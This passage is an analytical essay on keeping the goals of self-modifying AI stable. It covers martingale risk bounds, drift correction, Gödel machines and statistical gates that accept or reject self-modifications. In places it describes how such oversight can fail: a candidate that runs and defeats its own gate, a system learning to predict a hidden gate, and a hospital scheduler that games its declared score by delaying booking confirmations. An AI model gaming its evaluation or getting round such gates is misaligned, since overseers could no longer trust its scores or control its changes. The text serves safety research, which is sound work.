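Steinhardt doubted that an AI would need to prove its modifications safe, or that it could, though he was not highly confident. He suggested using a *martingale* from probability theory instead. This is a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. A gambler's wealth in a series of fair bets is an example. Steinhardt's idea was to balance any step towards failure with an equal chance of a step away from it, so that a bound on the risk could hold for an extremely long time even though every step involved chance.

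Wei Dai, another participant, asked which quantity he had in mind. Benja Fallenstein, who later co-wrote the work on the Löbian obstacle, replied with a worked example about a civilisation that wants to survive for ever. Let X be the share of the universe's resources that it controls, from 0 for none to 1 for all. If X ever reaches 0, the civilisation is finished and X stays at 0. Suppose it finds a strategy under which its expected share at any later time is at least its present share. Because X can never exceed 1,

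present share ≤ expected later share ≤ P(later share is above 0)

A civilisation that starts with 99% of the resources therefore has at least a 99% chance of surviving, however long it goes on. For an AI, Fallenstein replaced the share of resources with some measure of the system's quality that falls to 0 exactly when a catastrophe occurs.

Steinhardt noted that a quantity whose expected value never falls is properly called a submartingale. He had proposed using a supermartingale, whose expected value never rises. It can be thought of as a danger score that starts low and equals 1 when the system has failed. If the hospital program starts with a score of 0.01, the chance that the score ever reaches 1 is at most 1%, because if the chance were higher, the failed cases alone would bring the average above 0.01.

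This does not contradict the rule about finite sums, because the condition forces the risk per step to shrink. A theorem shows that a score that stays between 0 and 1 and never rises on average must settle down, so it cannot keep swinging by the same amount forever. A system that kept making equally dangerous changes could not satisfy the condition.

Fallenstein doubted that this helped, because it sounded like another way of requiring a positive chance of never failing, without showing how to achieve one. For example, let X be the probability, given everything known at the time, that the system will never fail. This X is a martingale for every system, safe or unsafe, because today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Fallenstein's inequality then reduces to the statement that the chance of survival is at least as great as itself. The inequality is informative only if X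 can be calculated without already knowing the chance of survival.

Engineers can sometimes find such a danger score. In *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Steinhardt and Tedrake had already used a variant of the supermartingale result to bound the chance that a physical system subject to random disturbances leaves a given region within a finite time. Their method, developed with robots in mind, searches for a barrier function, which gives every state a number and serves as the danger score. The search becomes a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve. The method relies on equations for how the system moves, and nobody has such equations for how an AI's goals respond to a rewrite.

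The condition also has to hold very precisely if the series is long. If the danger score can rise on average by up to *a* at each step, the chance that it reaches 1 within *n* steps is at most

starting score + n × a

For a billion steps to add no more than 1% to this bound, *a* must be at most 10⁻¹¹. This is the same figure as in Yudkowsky's argument, so the original difficulty returns if the process is only approximately a martingale.

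Steinhardt accepted that he had partly rephrased the problem, but thought the new phrasing was useful because it suggested a rule. An AI could take a risk only if it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by as much. One might define a single function that combined the danger to humanity with what the system knew about the world and about people's wishes, and forbid any action that would make this function worse in expectation. The system would calculate that expectation from its own probabilities, so people would need reason to think those probabilities were well calibrated.

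Yudkowsky replied that he did not know where to start on such a proposal, or where its basic statistical guarantees would come from. He said testing could provide them only if the cases were "i.i.d." (independent and all drawn from the same distribution), because otherwise every change of context breaks the guarantee. Steinhardt answered that plenty of statistical tests do not need that assumption.

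Steinhardt was right about the tests, but they don't remove the difficulty. A test can allow each result to depend on earlier ones and still provide no evidence about circumstances that never arose while it was running. If the hospital records the danger scores of 200 versions during ordinary weeks and then merges with a children's hospital, the records describe only how rewrites behaved before the merger. To connect the old cases with the new ones, the hospital needs either an assumption about how the program works, which creates a shared risk of the kind described above, or new data, which it has to wait for.

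### Drift that somebody corrects

Yudkowsky's argument treats corruption as sudden and permanent. Some goal drift may be gradual, and then it is possible to push back against it. Let d(k) be the distance between what version *k* pursues and what its makers meant it to pursue. Suppose that each round of correction leaves at most a fraction *c* of the existing distance, and that each rewrite adds at most *e*. Then

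d(k+1) ≤ c · d(k) + e

If *c* is below 1 and the distance starts at or below e/(1 − c), it stays there for ever. To see why, put the largest permitted distance into the right-hand side:

c · e/(1 − c) + e = e/(1 − c)

The hospital could measure the distance as the share of scheduling decisions that depart from the original objective. Suppose each rewrite adds at most one percentage point to that share, and the engineers remove a tenth of the existing departure every time. The share then never exceeds 10%, even after a billion rewrites. Without correction, it could reach 100% after a hundred rewrites. If the engineers removed only a hundredth of the departure each time, the limit would be 100%, which the share could never exceed anyway.

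So errors can occur at every step without accumulating. But the engineers need a way to measure distance from the original aim that doesn't drift along with the program. They also need *e* to be a true maximum. If one rewrite in a million disables the correction or causes a jump that nobody can reverse, a billion rewrites will almost certainly include one, and the formula for cumulative risk applies again, with one in a million as *p*.

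Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, tried to build a similar stabilising force into the system itself. His earlier design had relied on a fixed evaluator, but he now thought that no immutable component would be viable in an AI at or above human level. The parts that could change would find ways around the part that could not, and the system might ask, bribe or negotiate with others to change it. He proposed a *metagoal* instead, meaning a goal about how the system manages its other goals. If G(t) is the system's goal at time *t* and *N* is a fixed interval, the metagoal is to ensure that

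distance from G(t) to G(t+N) < c × distance from G(t−N) to G(t)

for some *c* below 1. In other words, each change of goal should be smaller than the previous change by at least a fixed factor.

This compares each goal with its predecessor, whereas the correction in the hospital compares it with the original. If the first change has a size of 0.05 and *c* is 0.9, the goal eventually settles, but possibly in the wrong place, up to 0.5 away from where it began, which is ten times the first change.

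Random disturbances make the difference larger. Goertzel recognised that they would keep the changes from dying out, and expected a small, steady "tremor", like that of a damped spring that keeps getting nudged. He thought the metagoal would still prevent unbounded drift. But a spring has a resting position to which it returns, and the metagoal does not supply one. If the system made a million independent changes of size 0.001 in random directions, its goal would typically end up at a distance of about

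0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1

from the original, although no single change was larger than the tremor. The metagoal limits how fast the goal moves. That suits the second aim in Goertzel's paper, which he calls moderated goal evolution and which only tries to keep the pace of change near a target.

The proposal relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If a rule brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, then applying it repeatedly leads from every starting point to the same final point. Goertzel argues that the metagoal makes the system's whole development behave like this on average. This inference is doubtful, because making successive changes within one system smaller does not bring two different systems closer together. Suppose one system's goal starts at 0 and moves by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, while another's starts at 1 and moves by the same amounts. They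 settle at 0.2 and 1.2, still 1 apart.

If the development did contract in this way, the theorem implies that a system would end up in the same condition whether it started with good goals or terrible ones. That condition would be stable, but the makers' original goals would survive only if it happened to include them.

Goertzel presents his argument as semi-formal and lists seven ways it can fail. For instance, the system may put too little effort into the metagoal, or rare extreme events may outweigh the average. The measure of distance may miss the changes that matter, and repeated self-modification may weaken the metagoal's influence. He thinks absolute guarantees are unrealistic and wants to make stable goals more likely. His metagoal might do that, but he gives no figure for the improvement, so it cannot yet support a bound on the risk.

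### Systems that are almost perfect

Goals can also go wrong without random corruption. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent that always chooses optimally, and judges modifications by its current utility function, will install only successors that serve that function equally well. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied what happens when the agent's choices are slightly less than optimal in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*.

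In their model the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ. The most it can ever expect is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the total discounted value it can expect is at most ε below the best possible. An agent that meets this standard when it starts can still do much worse later. Looking ahead from step *t*, and without discounting for the steps already past, its expected loss can be as large as

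min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The proof is short. A loss at step *t* is multiplied by γ^(t−1) when the agent evaluates it from the first step, so the agent can lose up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step *t* and still be within ε of the best value at the start. The second part of the formula is the most the agent could lose.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss is about 0.03 at step 100 and 1.5 at step 500, and it reaches the maximum of 100 after about 917 steps. Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent whose loss comes within a factor of γ of this bound. It installs a successor at every step. The successors earn the full utility of 1 at each of the first 917 steps, and every later version earns nothing. Discounted to the first step, this permanent failure is a loss of at most 0.01 out of 100.

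Making the first version more accurate delays the maximum possible loss only a little. If ε were a thousand times smaller, the possible loss would still reach its maximum after about 1,600 steps. The possible loss grows because a discounting agent gives almost no weight to what happens that far ahead, so even a tiny tolerance at the start allows total failure later. Anyone who discounts the future at the same rate has no reason to object, but people who will be alive at step 918 do.

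A mistake in the goal itself behaves quite differently. Suppose the agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. It may overrate a bad option by 0.01 and underrate a good one by 0.01, and so lose up to 0.02 per step. Its total loss is at most

2ε/(1 − γ) = 2

out of 100, and this limit does not grow with time. The two errors have the same size only as numbers. The optimiser's 0.01 is a share of a total of 100, while the goal error is 0.01 out of 1 at every step, so in proportion the goal error is a hundred times larger. Even so, it can cost only 2, and the smaller error can cost everything.

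Tětek and colleagues found that wrong beliefs about the world also do not make a perfect optimiser deteriorate over time, although such an optimiser may be nearly useless from the beginning. If the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01, their formula allows a loss of about 99.5 out of 100 from the first step, and they show that the formula overstates the worst possible loss by at most a factor of two.

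These are worst cases, and the paper does not claim that every slightly imperfect agent will end like this. In its model, the agent can modify itself without limit at any step. The model assumes that modifications have no direct effect on the outside world, that the utility function neither rewards nor punishes them as such, and that the agent discounts at a constant rate over an endless future. The agent's error has a fixed maximum size, but within that limit it can take whatever form does the most harm. If errors were random instead, the result might be milder.

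The bound also depends on requiring only the first version to meet the standard. If every successor had to come within 0.01 of the best value available from its own step onwards, no version could lose more than 0.01. Somebody would have to check each successor when it took over, which is far more work than checking only the first.

Finally, no human corrects the agent's goals, knowledge or behaviour at any point. Tětek and colleagues say their results can be read as a further argument for research on keeping AI systems open to correction. In their worst case, the agent performs perfectly up to step 917, so its performance would give people no warning. To act earlier, they would have to learn from the policy itself what it would do next.

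## Statistical tests in place of a proof for each modification

Checking each successor before it takes over would prevent the late collapse in that worst case. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design based on such a check. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and may be bad at it. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the utility function and whatever people know about the environment. It tries out pairs of a rewrite and a proof until it finds a proof that

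expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is

The machine then makes the rewrite. The left-hand side includes all the later rewrites that this one would lead to. If the machine left its code alone, it would keep searching, so the right-hand side already includes any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial search method. The machine can even replace its utility function if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one. It is in effect the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, with the added requirement that it prove each modification is an improvement before making it.

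Such a machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory, which for a trained neural network is probably nearly all of them. The axioms can include probabilities, and Schmidhuber remarked that no theorem is certain on real hardware, which makes errors. But the machine would still need axioms for deriving how well a retrained network will perform. Nobody has these, so engineers test the network instead.

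### A test for each change

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rule that a system must justify a change before making it, but replaces the proof with a statistical test. The procedure, called a *gate*, accepts or rejects each proposed modification by comparing the candidate with the incumbent, the version now in use, on a *declared score*. This score is a measurable quantity between 0 and 1, averaged over a stated distribution of cases, and it may differ from what people care about. The hospital might count each day as one case, have both versions schedule the same day, and use the share of patients treated on time as the score.

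Each attempt to change the system has five steps:

1. The system proposes candidates by any method it likes, and may screen them on development data.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the score, the sampling rule and the test.
3. It reserves part of the error budget for this attempt and records the amount before anyone sees a result.
4. It runs both versions on fresh cases.
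5. If the evidence reaches the threshold, the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the old version stays.

Freezing matters because the best of twenty useless candidates will usually look good on the data the system used to pick it. The reservation has to count every attempt, including those that fail or crash. If a restart reset the count, the system could retry a useless change until the change passed by chance.

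The engineers must also decide whether they are testing a single trained network or the procedure that trained it. A certificate for one network does not apply to the next network that the same procedure produces. To certify the procedure, they would have to run it many times and treat each run as one case.

### The guarantee and its proof

A false acceptance occurs when the gate accepts a candidate whose true average score is no higher than the incumbent's. Let δ be the error budget and α_k the part of it reserved for attempt *k*. The theorem has two conditions:

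- If candidate *k* is not an improvement, the chance that its test accepts it, given everything that happened before the test, is at most α_k.
- The amounts α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … never add up to more than δ.

It then follows that

P(the system ever accepts a non-improving change) ≤ δ

The proof takes a few lines. If candidate *k* is an improvement, attempt *k* cannot produce a false acceptance. If it is not, the first condition limits the chance to α_k. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false acceptance is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is at most δ. (The reserved amounts may depend on earlier results. The argument then uses their expected values, whose sum also cannot exceed δ.)

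The attempts need not be independent. This is essential because each candidate depends on earlier decisions. Yudkowsky had asked where statistical guarantees could come from when cases are no longer independent draws from one distribution. Wu and colleagues require valid sampling only within each attempt, after the candidate is frozen. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to draw fresh cases independently from the declared distribution.

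One suitable set of levels is α_k = δ/[k(k+1)]. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the third about 0.42%. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the infinitely many levels add up to exactly 5%. The shrinking levels limit testing errors in the same way that the extra rounds of checking limited missed errors in the previous section.

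There is therefore at least a 95% probability that every accepted change raises the true average score, as long as the distribution and how the score is defined stay the same. The theorem does not guarantee that the gate will accept any changes, since a gate that rejected every proposal would also satisfy it.

### Looking at the data more than once

Engineers would like to stop a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but an ordinary significance test does not allow this. If they check after every hundred cases and stop at the first good result, a useless candidate gets many chances to pass by luck, and the true error rate rises above the stated one.

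Wu and colleagues avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it on the candidate in each case. If the candidate's score exceeds the incumbent's by X, which can be negative, the gambler's wealth changes to

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λX)

When the candidate is not an improvement, X is zero or less on average, so the expected wealth never rises. This makes the wealth a supermartingale, like the danger score in the previous section, and the same inequality applies. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks it. With α set to 2.5%, the gate accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 40.

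Suppose each case has a right answer and λ is 0.2. A case that only the candidate gets right multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and one that only the incumbent gets right multiplies it by 0.8. Cases that both get right or both get wrong leave it unchanged. Twenty-one wins without a loss would be enough to accept the candidate. A win and a loss together multiply the wealth by 0.96, so betting too much on a small but real advantage tends to lose money. To hedge, the engineers can divide the initial stake among several values of λ and add up the proceeds. They have to fix the values and the shares beforehand, because picking the most successful λ afterwards would invalidate the test.

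### The cost of evidence

A simpler test fixes the number of cases, *n*, in advance and looks only once. Wu and colleagues give a condition under which it will accept a candidate with a true gain of μ with probability at least 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

With an error budget of 0.05, a gain of 0.01 and a 90% chance of acceptance (β = 0.1), the first attempt, at α₁ = 0.025, needs about 236,000 paired observations. The hundredth, at a level of about five in a million, needs about 503,000. That level is some 5,000 times stricter but requires only slightly more than twice the evidence. By the same formula, the billionth attempt would need about 1.3 million observations. So the long series of modifications that worried Yudkowsky does not make this kind of test impractical, provided that the amount of evidence can grow. Small gains are a bigger problem, since a gain of 0.001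 would require a hundred times as many observations.

Each of the hospital's cases is one day, so collecting 236,000 cases would take nearly 650 years. The hospital could instead simulate days or draw them repeatedly from its records, but the certificate would then apply only to the simulator or to those recorded days.

The condition is sufficient for one rather crude test, which allows for differences anywhere between −1 and 1, but other tests can require less. Two versions of a program usually agree on most cases, and a test that uses only the disagreements can need far fewer cases. If only the candidate were right in 2.5% of cases and only the incumbent in 1.5%, the gain would again be 0.01, but a little over 4,000 cases would be enough at the first attempt.

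### What the gate did in experiments

Wu and colleagues began with a problem small enough that they could know the true effect of every change. The system had to calculate 36 integrals with Simpson's rule, a standard method that divides an interval into pieces. It could choose the number of pieces from a list of seven options, from 8 to 64, and its score was the share of integrals it calculated to within a given tolerance. It started with 16 pieces, and each proposal moved it one or two places along the list.

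For each of two tolerances, they ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds. Every proposal first went through a screening on eight randomly drawn integrals. One policy accepted whatever passed. Two others went on to a betting test with up to 1,024 further comparisons, either at a separate 5% level for every change or with one 5% budget for the whole trajectory. The results at a tolerance of 0.001 were:

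| Policy | Trajectories with a non-improving change | Average final score | Average number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Separate 5% tests | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| One 5% budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Every faulty trajectory under screening contained a change that made the score worse, not just one that had no effect. Even so, screening finished less than two points behind the gates and used about a ninth of the resources. At the stricter tolerance of 0.0001, it made no errors and reached the same final score as the gates, 60.96%. The gate is useful when a quick look at the data is misleading, which in this experiment depended on the tolerance.

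The budget also did no better than separate tests, although only the budget comes with a guarantee for the whole trajectory. Forty independent tests that each erred 5% of the time would produce at least one error in 87% of trajectories. The betting tests produced errors in far fewer trajectories than that.

In a second experiment, the budget did reduce errors, but it also reduced progress. Wu and colleagues simulated changes whose effects were known. Some were useful, some were harmful, and 30% had no effect. Each test was limited to 512 noisy observations. Across four settings, separate tests let through at least one non-improving change in 3.35% to 3.95% of trajectories, and the budget cut this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect. Harmful changes got past the separate tests in at most one trajectory out of 2,000.

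The budget also led the gate to reject useful changes. In the setting where the largest available gain was 0.10 and past success did not affect later proposals, the gate accepted 0.32 useful changes per trajectory, compared with 1.30 for separate tests, and the final score was about a quarter as high. By the tenth attempt, the test had only a 4.6% chance of accepting a gain of 0.10. A better test could not have helped much, because no test limited to 512 such observations could exceed 14.6% at that level. The theorem counts accepting a harmless change as an error, just like accepting a harmful one. In these simulations, the gate mainly kept out harmless changes, and a lot of progress was lost as a result.

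The third experiment used a real neural network, which sorted photographs into 100 categories. In each round, Wu and colleagues trained three copies of the incumbent further, each with a different learning rate (the size of the training steps), and chose the one that performed best on development images. They then compared that copy with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of 49,968 images.

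In the first round, only the candidate was right in 3,941 draws and only the incumbent in 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. In the second, the new candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points higher on the development images, but it won 401 draws and lost 405 in the test, so the gate kept the incumbent. In a final check on 12,804 other images, the original network scored 65.36%, the accepted one 77.35% and the rejected one 77.39%, so the rejection avoided no visible harm. Each test took about 32 seconds, compared with about 70 minutes to train three copies, so the effort of gathering evidence is hardly an objection where cases are this easy to obtain.

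This run shows that the procedure can be carried out on a real network, but two attempts are too few to show how often the gate errs over a long series. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues also treat several earlier results more cautiously. In one, a run of 40 proposals on the same kind of images, the system adopted changes at rounds 6 and 21. When they recalculated the lower bound on the gain from the second change under stated assumptions, it was below zero, so they now call the run exploratory.

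### Gradual decline in approved medical software

Wu and colleagues claim no new statistical tools. They credit *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) by Philip Thomas and colleagues, which already gave probabilistic guarantees for repeated updates to a policy. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a rule of this type to cars. The driving system adopts a new policy only if a high-confidence lower bound on the new policy's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance.

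The closest predecessor comes from medicine. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update medical software under a plan approved in advance, without a new review for each change. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what such a plan would have to require. They worried about "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. A trial may approve a new drug if it is at most slightly worse than the current one. If each new drug is compared only with the one approved before it, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first.

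Feng and colleagues simulated this for a diagnostic program with two measures, the share of ill patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. They allowed a loss of up to five percentage points in one measure if the other improved. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the last in one measure and 1.25 points better in the other, alternating which measure got worse. Every step is acceptable under this rule, but both measures are 1.25 points lower after two steps and would be 12.5 points lower after twenty.

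A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one consistently allowed this decline. Policies that compared each version with all previously approved versions, and also controlled the error rate over time, limited it. But when Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that first improved and then alternately worsened and improved, comparing only with the last approved version gave the best average performance, and comparing only with the first version gave the worst.

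Feng and colleagues also noticed that a fixed lifetime budget leaves less and less for later changes, so they counted errors only within a moving window. The manufacturer regained budget as old tests dropped out of the window. This weakens the guarantee from "probably no bad approval ever" to "few bad approvals in any recent period".

A gate that requires a strict improvement in one score prevents this kind of creep, except through false acceptances. It relies on whoever defines the score to balance the different measures. If the hospital's score were the average of two measures, a program could get steadily worse on one as long as it gained more on the other.

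### Gates for agents that rewrite their own tools

Several papers from 2026 apply such gates to AI agents that rewrite their *harness* (the prompts, tools and code around the language model) while the model itself stays fixed. *PACE* (2026) introduced a betting-style test for these agents because existing agents accepted changes based on a measured score without accounting for chance.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built a larger system called SEA, in which every change must pass a gate and draws on a fixed error budget. One of these gates extends Wu and colleagues' gate to address a problem it leaves open. An agent may behave differently after adopting a change, and so encounter different cases from those in the test. Sengupta's gate subtracts an allowance for this shift from the measured gain. The size of the allowance depends on how strongly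 the agent's changes affect its cases, which someone has to know or assume. Sengupta says that the parts of this gate have published guarantees but that nobody has proved the combination safe.

Sengupta left this gate out of the experiments because it took too long, so the results are not evidence about it. In single runs without the gate, SEA raised the number of solved software problems from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another.

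Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, first released under the name Safe Harness, deal with changes that repair some failures and break things that used to work. They split the tasks into those the agent now fails and those it now gets right, with a task counting partly as each if the results vary. A change is sure to raise the average score if

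gain from failed tasks > (1 − failure rate) × average change on successful tasks

where the gain counts each failed task by its share of all tasks, and the right-hand side treats every change on successful tasks as a possible loss. If an agent fails 20% of the time and its results on the other tasks move by 0.02 on average, the repaired failures must add more than 0.016 to the overall score. The gate checks both quantities on a validation set and leaves a margin for sampling error. If the chances of error at all steps add up to at most 5%, then with at least 95% probability the total improvement is at least the sum of the gains the gate guaranteed at each step.

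These margins create a ceiling. With a failure rate of 5%, a permitted change of 0.02 and a combined measurement error of 0.03, the gate cannot approve anything once the average score reaches

1 − 0.95 × 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.951

Better changes may still exist, but this gate cannot detect them. Cai and colleagues can exceed the ceiling with a rule that measures a candidate's actual losses on successful tasks, though certifying gains can take more data as the gains shrink.

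In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) consider limiting the chance of even one false acceptance too conservative. Their gate, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are worse by more than a set tolerance, so each acceptance makes room for later ones. In experiments with two language models on reading and programming tasks, the average error share was 45.59% for a gate that accepted any change with a higher validation score and 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also achieved higher final scores than the other statistical gates.

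This trade seems sensible for routine performance, but it gives the wrong guarantee for the modifications Yudkowsky had in mind, where one bad acceptance could be catastrophic. If the permitted share is 5%, a system that accepts a hundred changes may adopt five bad ones and stay within the limit. The tolerance could also bring back bio-creep, because fifty changes that each lost just under a tolerance of 0.01 would lower the score by almost 0.5 without any of them counting as an error. That did not happen in the experiments, where the 2.78% figure includes every accepted change that failed to improve the score.

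TRUST also reuses its validation data, as did the image experiment by Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues needed no correction because they drew new random samples each time and claimed only that the candidate was better on that fixed pool of images. Gao and colleagues, however, make a claim about new tasks from the same source. A system that learns from its validation results may come to suit the validation tasks in particular, so they raise the standard of evidence for any task the gate has used before. The guarantee holds only if this correction is at least as large as the actual bias from reuse.

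### A certified score

All these gates can certify only a declared score on a declared distribution, so the hospital would need new evidence after a merger like the one in the previous section. An average can also improve while a rare disaster becomes possible. Suppose a new version treats two percentage points more patients on time, but once in 10,000 days it loses the list and treats nobody. The disaster lowers the average by about 0.0001 and the improvement raises it by 0.02, so the gate should accept the new version. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses of this kind.

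The system must also be unable to alter the gate. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the access to test data, the test and the record of the error budget in a protected layer, like the fixed evaluator in Goertzel's early design. Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite its own proof searcher if it can prove that this is useful, but passing a statistical gate does not allow a system to change the protected layer. Any such change needs a separate argument.

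Even a perfectly protected gate cannot distinguish between two candidates that produce the same scores but would pursue different goals in other circumstances. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how this could lead to drift. If a system selects updates by a proxy for usefulness, and the evaluation omits a relevant constraint, the system may keep changes that are safe only under test conditions. The survey presents this as a possibility and does not claim that usefulness and safety necessarily conflict.

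In the hospital, the protected evaluator might take the start of each patient's wait from the program's own booking records. Version 40, which delays confirming bookings, would then truly have a higher declared score than version 39. Accepting it would not be a false acceptance, so the 5% limit would not apply, and a larger test would only make the gate more likely to accept it.

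## What no automatic gate can guarantee

The hospital's gate accepted version 40 because its declared score had risen. The engineers might replace the declared score with the thing they care about. They would then want the gate to be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a change that fails to improve the system, and *complete*, meaning that it never rejects a change that improves it. Rejecting every change makes a gate sound, and accepting every change makes it complete, so the difficulty is achieving both. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for every possible program, even if the definition of improvement is exactly right.

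### A candidate that defeats its gate

The theorem treats an AI system as a program in a general-purpose language, with no limit on how long it may run. Each program has a score that depends only on what the program does, not on how its code is written. In the simplest version, the score is 1 if the program, when started on a fixed input, eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate is also a program. It receives the current system and a candidate, always stops, and outputs yes or no, and its output must be correct for every pair.

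Take any such gate, and a current system that scores 0. Now consider a candidate that works like this:

1. It runs the gate on the current system and on the candidate's own code.
2. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1.

The candidate can contain a copy of the gate, and Kleene's recursion theorem lets it obtain its own code. The first step always finishes, because the gate always stops. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. The engineers could patch the gate to recognise this candidate, but the same method would produce a new candidate that the patched gate misjudges.

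The result is close to Rice's theorem. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure that always stops can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. When the current system scores 0, "this candidate is an improvement" is a property of that kind, so Rice's theorem already rules out a sound and complete gate. Moser and colleagues describe their tools as classical and claim novelty only for applying them to gates on self-improvement. Rice's theorem also covers goal drift if drift means a change in what the program does. For example, no gate can decide for every scheduler whether it would ever delay a booking to improve its figures. Unlike the Löbian obstacle, this limit applies even to gates that use no proofs.

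Finding an improvement is no easier than judging whether a candidate is one. Suppose a procedure takes the code of a candidate generator and must return an improvement if the generator ever produces one. The procedure fails on a generator that runs it on the generator's own code. Such a generator produces good candidates if the procedure would return nothing, and only bad ones if it would return something.

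### Randomised and hidden gates

If a candidate can predict its gate's answer, an obvious defence is to have the gate flip coins. The candidate then can't know a particular decision in advance, but a gate that stops however the coins land must still be right less than two thirds of the time on some pair of programs. If it were right at least two thirds of the time on every pair, a deterministic program could work through all the possible sequences of flips, add up the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever that is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate without any randomness, which the theorem rules out. The same argument works for any limit on errors below one half.

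Hiding the gate's code has a similar effect. The candidate that defeats the gate still exists, but a system that cannot see the code cannot write that candidate on purpose. Moser and colleagues call this a defence against a specific attacker, and they expect it to weaken with use, because each acceptance, rejection or leaked comment helps the system predict the gate. Letting the gate remember earlier decisions does not help, because for each state of its memory, some candidate defeats the gate. Their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always stops with an answer. Human reviewers could therefore do better, though the theorems provide no evidence that they do.

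All of these results concern the worst possible program, not how often a gate would encounter one. Suppose proposals come from a fixed distribution. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so some finite collection of pairs accounts for all but a millionth of the proposals. A table of correct answers for that collection would be a gate that errs, on average, at most once in a million proposals. Nobody knows how to fill in such a table, but its existence shows that the theorem does not rule out a low average error over a known distribution.

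The distribution of proposals has to stay fixed once the engineers have chosen the gate. A system that learns what the gate accepts will change its proposals, and a low error rate on last year's proposals may then be weak evidence of the error rate on this year's.

### Gates that reject some good changes

It is easier to give up completeness. Like Schmidhuber's machine, the gate could require a proof that each change is an improvement, in a proof system that proves only true statements. Such a gate is sound, but the theorem implies that it must miss some improvements.

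Running a program long enough can confirm that it scores 1, but may not confirm that it scores 0, because that can require showing that the program will never stop. So no program can list all the true improvements, even if it runs forever. A program can, however, list everything a proof-checking gate would accept by going through all possible proofs in order. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many true improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them by hand to complete the list.

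This may matter less in practice than it sounds, because a developer whose good change fails the gate can often rewrite it in a form that is easier to prove. Moser and colleagues mention restricted languages for updates, in which a program can always work out how a change affects the score. The hospital would lose little by refusing any scheduler without an explicit limit on its running time. Statistical Gödel Machines also give up completeness.

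### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

With a time limit, a gate can be both sound and complete. Suppose the score counts only what a program achieves within T steps, and the system may propose only a fixed number of candidates, each within a separate time limit. The gate can then run every candidate for T steps and return the first that beats the current system. The self-referential trick fails here because the gate takes more than T steps, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself runs out of time and scores 0.

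The check is possible in principle but may take too much computation. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a proof from ongoing work that even simplified kinds of self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For a system that interacts with its surroundings, the exact calculation also requires a finite set of actions and observations, a fixed horizon, and known probabilities for how the surroundings respond. Those probabilities aren't known for a hospital, so its gate would have to use a model of the hospital for the calculation.

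Even if a gate of this kind is practical to run and perfectly accurate, it can still let a system get worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the time-limited score rises at every step while the true score falls.

Suppose the gate tests the hospital program on ten scheduling problems and allows one minute for each. The current version solves all ten but takes two minutes on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The next version solves the first problem instantly, never solves the last, and still needs two minutes for each of the other eight. Its measured score is 1 and its true score is 9. The version after that solves the first two instantly and never solves the last two, and so on. After five updates, the program solves five problems instantly and never solves the other five. The measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the true score has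 fallen from 10 to 5.

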